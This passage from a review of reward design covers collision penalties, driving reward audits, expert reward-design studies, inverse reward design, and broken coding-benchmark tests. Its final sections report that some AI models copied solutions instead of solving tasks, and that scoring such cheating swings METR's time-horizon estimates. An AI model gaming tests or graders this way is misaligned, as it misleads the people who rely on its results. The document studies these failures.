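| Collision penalty 10 | 10 | 17.3 mm | 90.2% | 55.6% | 18.0% |
| Penalty 0.2 and potential field | 30 | 47.9 mm | 94.3% | 94.3% | 89.4% |

Raising the penalty from 0.2 to 5 had no clear effect. A penalty of 10 cut collisions with the original pillars from 6.5% to 1.0% of episodes and widened the average clearance, but only 3 of the 10 runs kept more than 20 millimetres away. With the potential field, all 30 runs had a safe success rate of at least 50% on the thickest pillars, compared with 2 of the 10 runs with a penalty of 10.

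A collision penalty is the same whether the arm misses a pillar by 1 millimetre or by 50, so it favours a wider route only if that route makes a collision less likely. Because the pillars drift, an arm that passes close to one sometimes touches it, and a higher penalty increases the incentive to leave more room. But the pillars never drift more than 15 millimetres, so apart from randomness in the arm's own movements, a higher penalty creates no incentive to stay much further away than that. This may be why even a penalty of 10 produced an average clearance of only 17 millimetres.

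The arm also learned faster with the potential field. Half of the runs had stopped colliding for good by the first check, at 15,000 steps, while the median with the ordinary penalty of 0.2 was 127,500 steps. The field penalizes the arm for being near a pillar, not for moving closer to one, so despite its name it is not potential-based shaping, and it changes which policy is best. Hao intended this change, but it made paths about 19% longer, and at the end of training the arm reached the target in 93.5% of episodes instead of 99%.

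An older result also suggests that the size of a penalty is often the wrong thing to adjust. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) presents a set of grid puzzles in which agents can do lasting damage to their surroundings. Varying the penalty for such side effects produced an abrupt trade-off between reward and safety in one task. In the navigation task, agents did not learn a safe route at any penalty tested.

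### A small penalty that helped

Eftekhar, Hendrix and colleagues (2024), in *The One RING*, trained one policy, RING, to control robots of many shapes and sizes as they searched simulated houses for objects. The policy first learned to imitate expert routes and then trained by reinforcement learning. It earned 10 points for finding the object and a reward for getting closer than before, and it lost 0.01 points per step. A second version also lost 0.1 points for collisions. Eftekhar and colleagues tested both on 2,000 randomly generated robots in 2,000 houses.

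| Measure | No collision penalty | Penalty of 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success rate | 67.6% | 66.3% |
| Collision rate | 7.8% | 4.0% |
| Episodes without a collision | 46.9% | 60.6% |

With 2,000 episodes, chance alone can move a success rate by about a percentage point, so the small fall in success may be due to chance. The rise in collision-free episodes is much too large for this sampling error to explain, although another training run might give a somewhat different figure.

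RING had advantages over the MysteryPath agents. It could already find objects when reinforcement learning began, so it did not have to learn the task while being penalized for its mistakes. The policy could also already learn from a slight incentive to avoid collisions, because a blocked robot wastes steps, and the penalty strengthened that incentive. The expert routes RING had imitated also kept well away from obstacles.

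### Letting the robot continue after a collision

Most navigation experiments end the episode at the first collision. This protects a real robot, but in a simulator it removes the learner from the places where it most needs practice. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?*, let a simulated robot with a laser scanner collide several times before starting a new episode. The robot gained 10 points for reaching the goal, lost 10 for colliding, and earned additional reward for getting closer to the goal.

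The learning algorithm still treats each collision as the end of an episode, so the estimated return of the step that caused it is −10, with nothing added for what the robot does afterwards. If later rewards counted, the +10 for reaching the goal could cancel out the −10 for crashing. The change therefore gives the robot more practice without reducing the penalty for collisions.

Each version trained for 50,000 steps with 10 seeds. In the tests, any collision counted as failure. Allowing two collisions per training episode instead of one raised the average success rate from 93% to 96% on the training map and from 74% to 80% on an unfamiliar one. It also reduced the steps needed to reach success rates of 50%, 70% and 80% by at least 36.7%.

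Larger allowances helped less, and robots allowed 50 collisions per episode did worse than the standard version throughout training. A robot stuck against a wall can collide repeatedly in nearly the same way, which fills its stored experience with copies of one mistake. Discarding collisions in which the robot's heading had changed by less than 3 degrees made the size of the allowance matter less. On the training map, the gap between the best and worst allowance shrank from 7.2 to 3.0 percentage points.

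Wang and colleagues didn't vary the penalty, and their standard robots were already reaching the goal, so the experiment doesn't show whether extra collisions would get an agent moving again after it has stopped. Hao let the arm continue through the pillars, which is a cruder version of the same remedy, and this prevented a collapse.

### Adding the penalty later

If penalties mainly harm agents early in training, a designer could add one only after the agent has learned the task. *Collision-Aware Object-Goal Visual Navigation via Two-Stage Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Lian and Zhang, 2025) tested this on robots searching for objects in simulated rooms. For the first million episodes, collisions carried no penalty, and a separate network learned to predict from the camera image whether moving forward would cause a collision. For the next two million, the robot received these predictions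 and lost 0.5 points per collision.

The main measure was the share of episodes in which the robot found the object without colliding. The table shows the results for one navigation model, averaged over five training runs.

| Training method | Collision-free success |
| --- | --- |
| No collision penalty | 60.0% |
| Penalty of 0.1 from the start | 61.2% |
| Penalty of 0.1 and a reward for approaching the object | 61.5% |
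| Collision prediction trained alongside the policy | 61.6% |
| Prediction first, then a penalty of 0.5 | 65.3% |

The two-stage method also raised collision-free success by 2 to 9 percentage points in the other six combinations of model and dataset. But it differs from the plain penalty in three ways: the penalty starts later, it is five times as large, and the robot has a collision predictor. The fourth row suggests that prediction alone isn't enough, although that method uses the predictor differently. A fairer test of timing would compare two robots with the same predictor and the same penalty of 0.5, with the penalty starting later for one of them.

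Other evidence supports this. RING had learned from expert routes before it faced a collision penalty, and the simulated pedestrians usually did best when they learned to walk to their goals before training on energy use. But trained pedestrians could stop again when they lost the reward for approaching the goal, so a skilled agent keeps trying only if trying still scores higher than stopping under the new reward.

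### Budgets in place of fixed penalties

A constrained method adjusts the penalty during training to meet a limit on average collisions. Hao points out that such a limit doesn't by itself require any clearance. An arm that skims past a pillar without touching it meets even a limit of zero, but would hit a thicker one. To get a safety margin, the designer would have to penalize closeness, as the potential field does. Hao suggests combining the two methods but didn't test this.

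In MysteryPath, a budget would have to allow for the falls an agent needs to find the path. The GatedDeltaNet agents with a bonus fell about 7 times per episode. If an agent stopped taking risks, a budget of 10 falls would let the penalty shrink until exploring was worthwhile again, which can't happen with a budget of zero.

Even a well-chosen budget would probably not match the exploration bonuses. For a frozen agent, it would at best remove the penalty, and without a penalty or a bonus the networks with memory succeeded only 14% to 20% of the time. Malegaonkar and colleagues didn't test a constraint, so this is a prediction.

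### Comparing penalties across experiments

The penalties in these experiments range from 1/845 to 20, but these numbers can't be compared directly. Multiplying every reward in a task by 100 doesn't change which policies are better, so RING's penalty of 0.1 with a goal reward of 10 is equivalent to a penalty of 10 with a goal reward of 1,000. The unit also matters because the pedestrians received a penalty for every step of contact. If they had made 24 decisions per second instead of 12, the same penalty per step would have added up to twice as much for the same collision.

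The number of penalties that cancel out the reward for one arrival is more informative. The table uses the pedestrians' standard arrival reward and leaves out rewards for progress.

| Experiment | Penalty | Reward for arriving | Penalties that cancel one arrival | Cost of an ordinary step | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MysteryPath | 1/128 per step off the path | 1 | 128 | 0 | No success |
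| RING | 0.1 per collision | 10 | 100 | 0.01 | Fewer collisions |
| Pedestrians in a circle | 0.05 per step of contact | 10 | 200 | 0.005 | Highest success |
| Pedestrians at a crossing | 20 per step of contact | 10 | 0.5 | 0.005 | Most stood still |
| Robot arm | 5 per step in a pillar | 5 | 1 | 0.05 plus distance | No clear change |
| Robot with laser scanner | 10 per collision | 10 | 1 | 0 | 93% success |

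By this measure, the penalty in MysteryPath was slightly milder than RING's and more than 100 times milder than the one for the robot with the laser scanner. But only the MysteryPath agents failed completely. The robot with the scanner could detect obstacles before hitting them and earned reward as it made progress, while a MysteryPath agent could discover the path only by risking falls and earned no reward until it reached the goal.

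The ratio of the accident penalty to the per-step penalty shows how long a detour is worth taking to avoid an accident. For RING, one collision is penalized as much as 10 extra steps. In MysteryPath, steps on safe cells carry no penalty, so an agent that does not expect to reach the goal will take any number of extra steps to avoid a single fall.

Episode length matters because it determines how much reward the agent loses in total by doing nothing. In MysteryPath it loses none. The robot arm would lose 35 points by staying 30 centimetres from its target for 100 steps, seven times the reward for arriving. This probably explains why even a penalty of 10 didn't make the arm stand still. But a large loss for inaction is safe only if the agent can't escape it by failing. In Island Navigation, an agent that wanders for 50 steps loses as much reward as it would get for reaching the goal, and drowning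 prevented further losses.

The break-even calculation also depends on the agent's success rate, which none of these ratios includes. If we ignore step penalties, an agent that succeeds two thirds of the time under RING's rewards could collide about 67 times per episode before staying put would earn more reward. A MysteryPath beginner that succeeds 1% of the time reaches that point at its second fall.

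## Reward functions and automatic graders examined in practice

The break-even calculation for penalties also works on published rewards and doesn't require training an agent. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) used it to find the crash rate above which a self-driving car would earn more reward by staying parked. They collected 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten in detail, usually by writing to the researchers who designed the rewards.

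### The crash rate at which parking pays

The calculation compares three trips. In the first the car reaches its destination, in the second it crashes halfway, and in the third it stays parked until time runs out. Call the returns S, X and I (for success, crash and idling). If the car completes n trips for every crash, driving and parking earn the same when

nS + X = (n + 1)I, which gives n = (I − X)/(S − I).

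One of the ten rewards is for crossing a road junction. The car gains 1 point for reaching the other side and loses 10 for a collision and 0.01 for every 0.2-second step. Knox and colleagues assume that a crossing takes 4 seconds and covers about 20 metres, and that the time limit is 20 seconds.

| Trip | Calculation | Return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reaches the other side | 1 − 20 × 0.01 | 0.8 |
| Crashes halfway | −10 − 10 × 0.01 | −10.1 |
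| Stays parked | −100 × 0.01 | −1 |

So n = 9.1/1.8, or about 5, which means that a car that crashes once for every five successful crossings gets about the same reward as a parked car. Including the half crossing before each crash, that is one collision every 110 metres.

The time limit was 60 seconds at junctions where something blocks the view, so a parked car loses 3 points there instead of 1 and n falls to about 1.9. Driving then scores higher than staying parked even with a crash every 47 metres, although the collision penalty hasn't changed.

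Nine of the ten rewards allowed this analysis, and in seven of them a crash halfway has a higher return than staying parked. Driving then pays even if every trip ends in a crash. The reward published with CARLA, a driving simulator, gives 1 point per metre of progress and, on Knox and colleagues' reading, subtracts 0.00002 points for wrecking the car. Crashing halfway along a one-kilometre route earns 501 points, while parking earns 0. The most cautious of the nine rewards still favours driving for a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the United States. (One of the nine comes from a racing video game, where road safety isn't the right standard.)

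A completed trip earns more than a crash under all nine rewards, so an agent that could drive perfectly should still do so. The rewards become a problem when the agent can't rule out a crash, as no real car can. Under the CARLA reward, crashing halfway loses about 500 points, nearly all for the distance the car didn't cover. A 1% risk of such a crash is therefore worth taking for six extra metres of progress.

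The obvious way to repair the junction reward is to raise the crash penalty. A designer who wanted at least 2,000 kilometres between crashes, or 100,000 crossings, would have to set the penalty at about 180,000 instead of 10. An agent that had just started training would then have a strong incentive to stay parked. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, but they don't think the true reward should depend on how well the agent currently drives. They suggest fixing the true penalty at a level people would accept, but training with a much lower penalty at first and raising it as the agent improves. They didn't test this, though the navigation experiments that added a penalty late give it some support.

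### Shaping that nobody labelled

Knox and colleagues found shaping in 13 of the 19 publications. Some rewards encouraged cars to stay in the middle of the lane, to overtake, or to avoid changing lanes. These behaviours usually go with good driving, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver. In the racing game, the designers noted that their cars missed the best line partly because the reward kept them in the centre of the track.

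Eight of the 13 publications were among the ten that Knox and colleagues studied closely. None of the eight stated which terms were shaping and which were the true reward, and none discussed a guarantee like the one for potential-based shaping. Most also evaluated their trained cars by a measure other than return. When such a car crashes, a reader can't tell whether it learned badly or learned the behavior that maximizes the reward.

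Even terms that measure outcomes can be hard to get right. If progress is scored as the share of the route covered, a car that always stops halfway averages 0.5, the same as a car that completes half of its trips and cancels the rest. Most passengers would much prefer the second car. Knox and colleagues propose expressing every outcome in money, so that the designer can add outcomes up without inventing weights. Some prices already exist, such as the US Department of Transportation's 2020 value of $11.6 million for a statistical life, but a price for a passenger's fright at late braking would be harder to find.

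The survey covers only 19 publications, all several years old. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still criticizes driving research for paying too little attention to reward design.

### Thirty experts design a reward

Eight research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. They wrote down a weighted sum, trained an agent, watched it and adjusted the weights. For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners, 22 of whom had used trial and error for their latest reward. To observe this process, they then gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning an hour each to train an agent in a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty.

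The grid has food in one corner, water in another and walls that block some moves. An episode lasts 200 steps. The agent is hungry on every step unless it has just eaten. It can eat only when it is at the food and isn't thirsty. On each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and then it has to go back to the water to drink. The true return is the number of steps on which the agent isn't hungry.

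Participants chose an algorithm, its settings and four rewards, one each for when the agent was both hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. Almost all participants (97%) added shaping, although they could have entered the true reward (0, 0, 1, 1) and any of the available algorithms could have learned from it.

Booth and colleagues checked the submitted rewards with value iteration, a planning method that computes a nearly optimal policy directly, so that bad luck in training couldn't affect the result. For each placement of food and water, they computed one policy from the participant's reward and discount factor and another from the true reward. They ran both for 100 episodes and compared the true returns. Of the 30 rewards, 25 passed when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 passed when they were in opposite corners. The reward was supposed to work for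 every placement, so the other 16 (53%) failed to encode the task as set.

One participant chose rewards of −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. Suppose food and water are nine steps apart, the longest distance in the smaller of the two grids used. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking earns about 0.3 per step. A trip to the food earns 9 × 0.3 on the way there, about 10 for eating until thirst returns, and −9 on the way back. That is 3.7 points in 28 steps, or 0.13 per step, even if the agent does not get thirsty on the way there, so the best policy is to keep drinking and never eat.

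The participant chose these numbers by ranking the four conditions from best to worst. Most of the experts (83%) reasoned like this at some point, while only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. Not being thirsty is useful only because it lets the agent eat, so rewarding it at every step treats a means as an end. Marklund and colleagues analysed the same mistake in rewards learned from human judgements, but these experts made it while writing rewards by hand, even though they knew the theory.

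Even if the 30 participants were a random sample of all such experts, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 70%. They weren't a random sample, since they came from four American universities and all but one were students. They also had only an hour, and a team with months to work on the task would probably notice an agent that never eats. But this task is far easier than driving, because it has only four numbers to set and a true reward that fits in one sentence.

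### Rewards that suit one algorithm

Booth and colleagues also report that 68% of experts (15 of 22) overfitted their rewards, meaning they tuned them to one algorithm or its settings. This figure covers only experts who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easiest layout.

To detect overfitting, Booth and colleagues took every reward a participant had tried and trained agents on it with standard versions of three algorithms. They counted the final choice as overfitted if, with any of the three, an abandoned reward led to over 20,000 more steps without hunger across 5,000 episodes. By this test, 15 participants had abandoned a reward that would have worked better than their final one with at least one standard algorithm. The threshold was low, since the margin averages only four steps per 200-step episode and the final reward needed to do worse in only one of several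 comparisons. The test also left out the participants' own settings, so it doesn't show that their final rewards were better under those settings.

Some of the gaps were large. With an algorithm called DDQN, one participant's abandoned rewards of −0.1, 0.1, −0.1 and 1 gave about 28 steps without hunger per episode, while the rewards they submitted, −5, 15, 5 and 100, gave 0.2. The submitted rewards divided by 100 are close to the abandoned ones, so scale may explain much of the gap. Scale doesn't affect how a reward ranks policies, but it can affect how an algorithm learns.

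A larger experiment without human participants supports the general claim. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 rewards with two discount factors, 0.99 and 0.8, and for each discount factor ranked the rewards by the true return they led to. The rank correlation was 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Part of this disagreement arises because a different discount factor can change which policy is best, as it did for the simulated pedestrians, rather than from differences in learning.

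The comparison between algorithms is cleaner and used 107 participant-written rewards that encode the task in easy layouts. Across the six pairings of four algorithms, the correlations between reward rankings ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. The rankings are noisy because each average comes from ten runs. With one reward, agents trained with DDQN went 46 steps without hunger, while those trained with another algorithm went almost none. In 30 further runs, the figures were about 28 and 3, which is still a very large gap.

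A researcher who tunes a reward with one algorithm and then uses it to compare several will therefore tend to favour that algorithm. Booth and colleagues recommend writing two rewards, one that states the task and one for training that the researcher may adjust for each algorithm. Knox and colleagues also recommend defining the two separately and reporting the return under each.

### A written reward as evidence

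The experts' rewards worked much more often in the easy layouts than in the hard ones. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) had already proposed that a robot could allow for this by treating the written reward as evidence of what its designer wants in the training environment, not as a definition of what is good everywhere.

They assume that a designer is more likely to write a proxy if it leads to good behaviour in training:

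P(proxy | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true return of the proxy's policy in training).

Here β measures how good the designer is at choosing a proxy reward. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward, given the proxy.

Suppose a robot in training can reach its target over eight cells of dirt, or over four cells of dirt and two of grass. The true reward subtracts 1 point for each cell of dirt. If it subtracts 3 for each cell of grass, the dirt route scores −8 and the grass route −10. If it subtracts 1 for grass, the routes score −8 and −6. The designer writes a proxy reward that makes the robot take the dirt route, and the only alternative was one that makes it take the grass route. With β = 1, the probability that the designer chooses the observed proxy is 1/(1 + e⁻²) ≈ 0.88 if the grass penalty is 3, and 0.12 if it is 1. If both penalties seemed equally likely beforehand,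 the robot should now be 88% sure that the penalty is 3.

Suppose the robot comes across lava, which the training map didn't contain. A true reward function that assigns lava −100 and one that assigns it 0 give the same returns in training, so the proxy is equally likely under both. The written reward therefore gives the robot no evidence about whether lava is harmful, even if it explicitly assigns lava 0.

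Knowing this isn't enough to keep the robot safe. Suppose it can take a short route over four cells of dirt and two of lava, or a detour over ten of dirt. The written reward is −1 per cell of dirt and 0 per cell of lava, so the short route has a return of −4 and the detour −10. If the robot instead treats lava as equally likely to be worth −100, 0 or +100 per cell, the average is still 0, and it still drives into the lava if it maximises the expected return. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore make the robot plan for the worst reward in a sample of plausible ones. The short route then has a return of −204, and the robot takes the detour.

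In their experiments, robots that planned like this entered lava less often than robots that took the reward literally, even when they had no label for lava and saw each cell only as a list of 50 numbers. The method worked less well when a classifier first sorted every cell into dirt, grass or target and the written reward scored those labels. The inference was harder because the robot was looking for a true reward that was a weighted sum of the 50 numbers, and the classifier's labels aren't such a sum. In another test, the readings from two sensors matched during training but not afterwards, and the written reward used only one of them. The cautious robot went to a target that both sensors recognised. A second camera could protect the grid robot from the misplaced camera in the same way.

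A robot this cautious will avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as well as unfamiliar lava. The method needs a list of candidate rewards that includes something close to the true one, and it has to solve a planning problem for many of them, which is slow in large environments. It also assumes that designers' mistakes are random and rarely serious. But Booth and colleagues' participants tended to make the same mistake, and five of the 30 rewards failed even in the easiest layouts. The robot could confidently infer the wrong intention from a reward like that.

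### Asking the designer

The robot could also ask the designer about the reward. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an agent that buys flights for a traveller, who would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She starts with a reward that subtracts 1 point per dollar, and the agent picks a $6 flight with a layover. She adds a penalty of 5 per stop, and the agent correctly picks a nonstop flight for $7. Because the agent has not wrongly chosen an overnight flight, she never notices that she forgot to penalize them, and the agent later buys a cheap overnight flight.

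Plain inverse reward design shows only that the $7 flight was the best of those on offer. In the active version, the user chooses between two reward functions that both ignore stops. One leads to a $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. She wants neither but prefers the daytime flight, so if the two are otherwise alike, avoiding the night must be worth more than $2 to her. Comparing inferior options can thus reveal preferences that naming the best option doesn't. With four candidate rewards, naming the best has four possible outcomes, while a full ranking has 24.

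The system picks the question it expects to learn the most from, which is one whose answer it can't predict but the designer can give with confidence. In Mindermann and colleagues' experiments, after as few as five questions, offering small sets of options led to better choices in new environments than plain inverse reward design. But the answers came from simulated designers whose errors followed the same formula, with the same β, that the system assumed, so real people's answers might be harder to interpret.

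Questions about the training environment don't help with lava either, because that environment has no lava, so the reward assigned to it doesn't affect what the robot does there. Demonstrations from only one environment leave the same gap. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) moves the questions to the environments the robot encounters in deployment, takes these environments in batches, and has the robot plan cautiously while it is still learning.

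### Tests that reject correct programs

For a language model that writes software, the grader is usually a set of tests. In SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from real software projects, the model gets a description of a bug and has to fix it. The tests come from the fix that the project adopted, and they can require details of that fix that are not in the description.

OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, from February 2026, describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. In 59.4% of the problems, they found faults in the tests or description serious enough to make the problem extremely hard or impossible for anyone to solve. In 35.5%, the tests required specific implementation details and so rejected programs that worked. One set of tests, for example,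 imports a function by name, so a program without a function of that name fails before the tests check its behavior.

Other tests check for things the description leaves out. In one case, the original repair fixed three faults in a mathematical function, but the description covered only the third. OpenAI found that models often fixed that fault but failed the tests for the other two.

The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which were difficult for a strong model and therefore more likely to be faulty. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. A model that solved every problem except these would score about 84%. A higher score would have to come from lucky guesses about what the tests require, or from having seen the answers.

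OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Its public set has 731 tasks in four programming languages, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. Later in 2026 OpenAI audited this benchmark too, estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks are broken, and withdrew its recommendation. In *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong forum discussion, one participant reported a separate audit of the full set and judged 15% to 24% of the cases unsolvable, some because the tests require class names that the task never gives. The two estimates may differ because "broken" covers more than "unsolvable". If either estimate holds for the public set, more than a hundred of its tasks are affected.

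These audits examined tests used to evaluate finished models. If a developer used the same tests as a reward, the effect would depend on how many attempts passed. If every attempt that GRPO compares fails, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from that problem, which wastes computing time but does no other harm. If six of eight attempts are correct but only one of those happens to use the name the tests require, the average reward is 1/8, so GRPO makes that attempt more likely and the other seven less likely, including five that were correct. Over many such problems, the model would learn to guess at hidden conventions.

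This follows from how the algorithm works and isn't a measured result. Lin and colleagues' simulated arm learned its task despite a very high rate of missed successes. But those errors were random, whereas a narrow test rejects the same kinds of program every time. A rising benchmark score would not prove that the tests were sound either, because some models' scores rose even with random rewards.

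### Attempts that cheat

Tests can also pass a model that hasn't done the work. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' own records instead of solving the tasks. Used as a reward, such a test would produce the more damaging kind of error, a false success that the model can keep repeating.

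The way an evaluator scores attempts in which a model cheated can greatly change the result. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026, METR's estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored cheating, and it did not regard them as robust.

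Suppose a model succeeds honestly in 40% of attempts at 50-hour tasks, cheats in 30% and fails in 30%. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 40%, so its time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, is below 50 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70% and the horizon is above 50 hours. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating gives 40/70, or 57%, which also puts the horizon above 50 hours. On the longest tasks, the success rate may fall only slowly as length increases, in which case a modest change in the rate changes the horizon a lot.

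None of these rules recovers how well the model could have done without cheating. Counting every cheat as a failure underrates a model that could have solved some of those tasks honestly, while the model gets credit for tasks it didn't solve if every cheat counts as a success. Leaving out the cheated attempts assumes that the model cheats equally often on tasks it could solve and tasks it couldn't.
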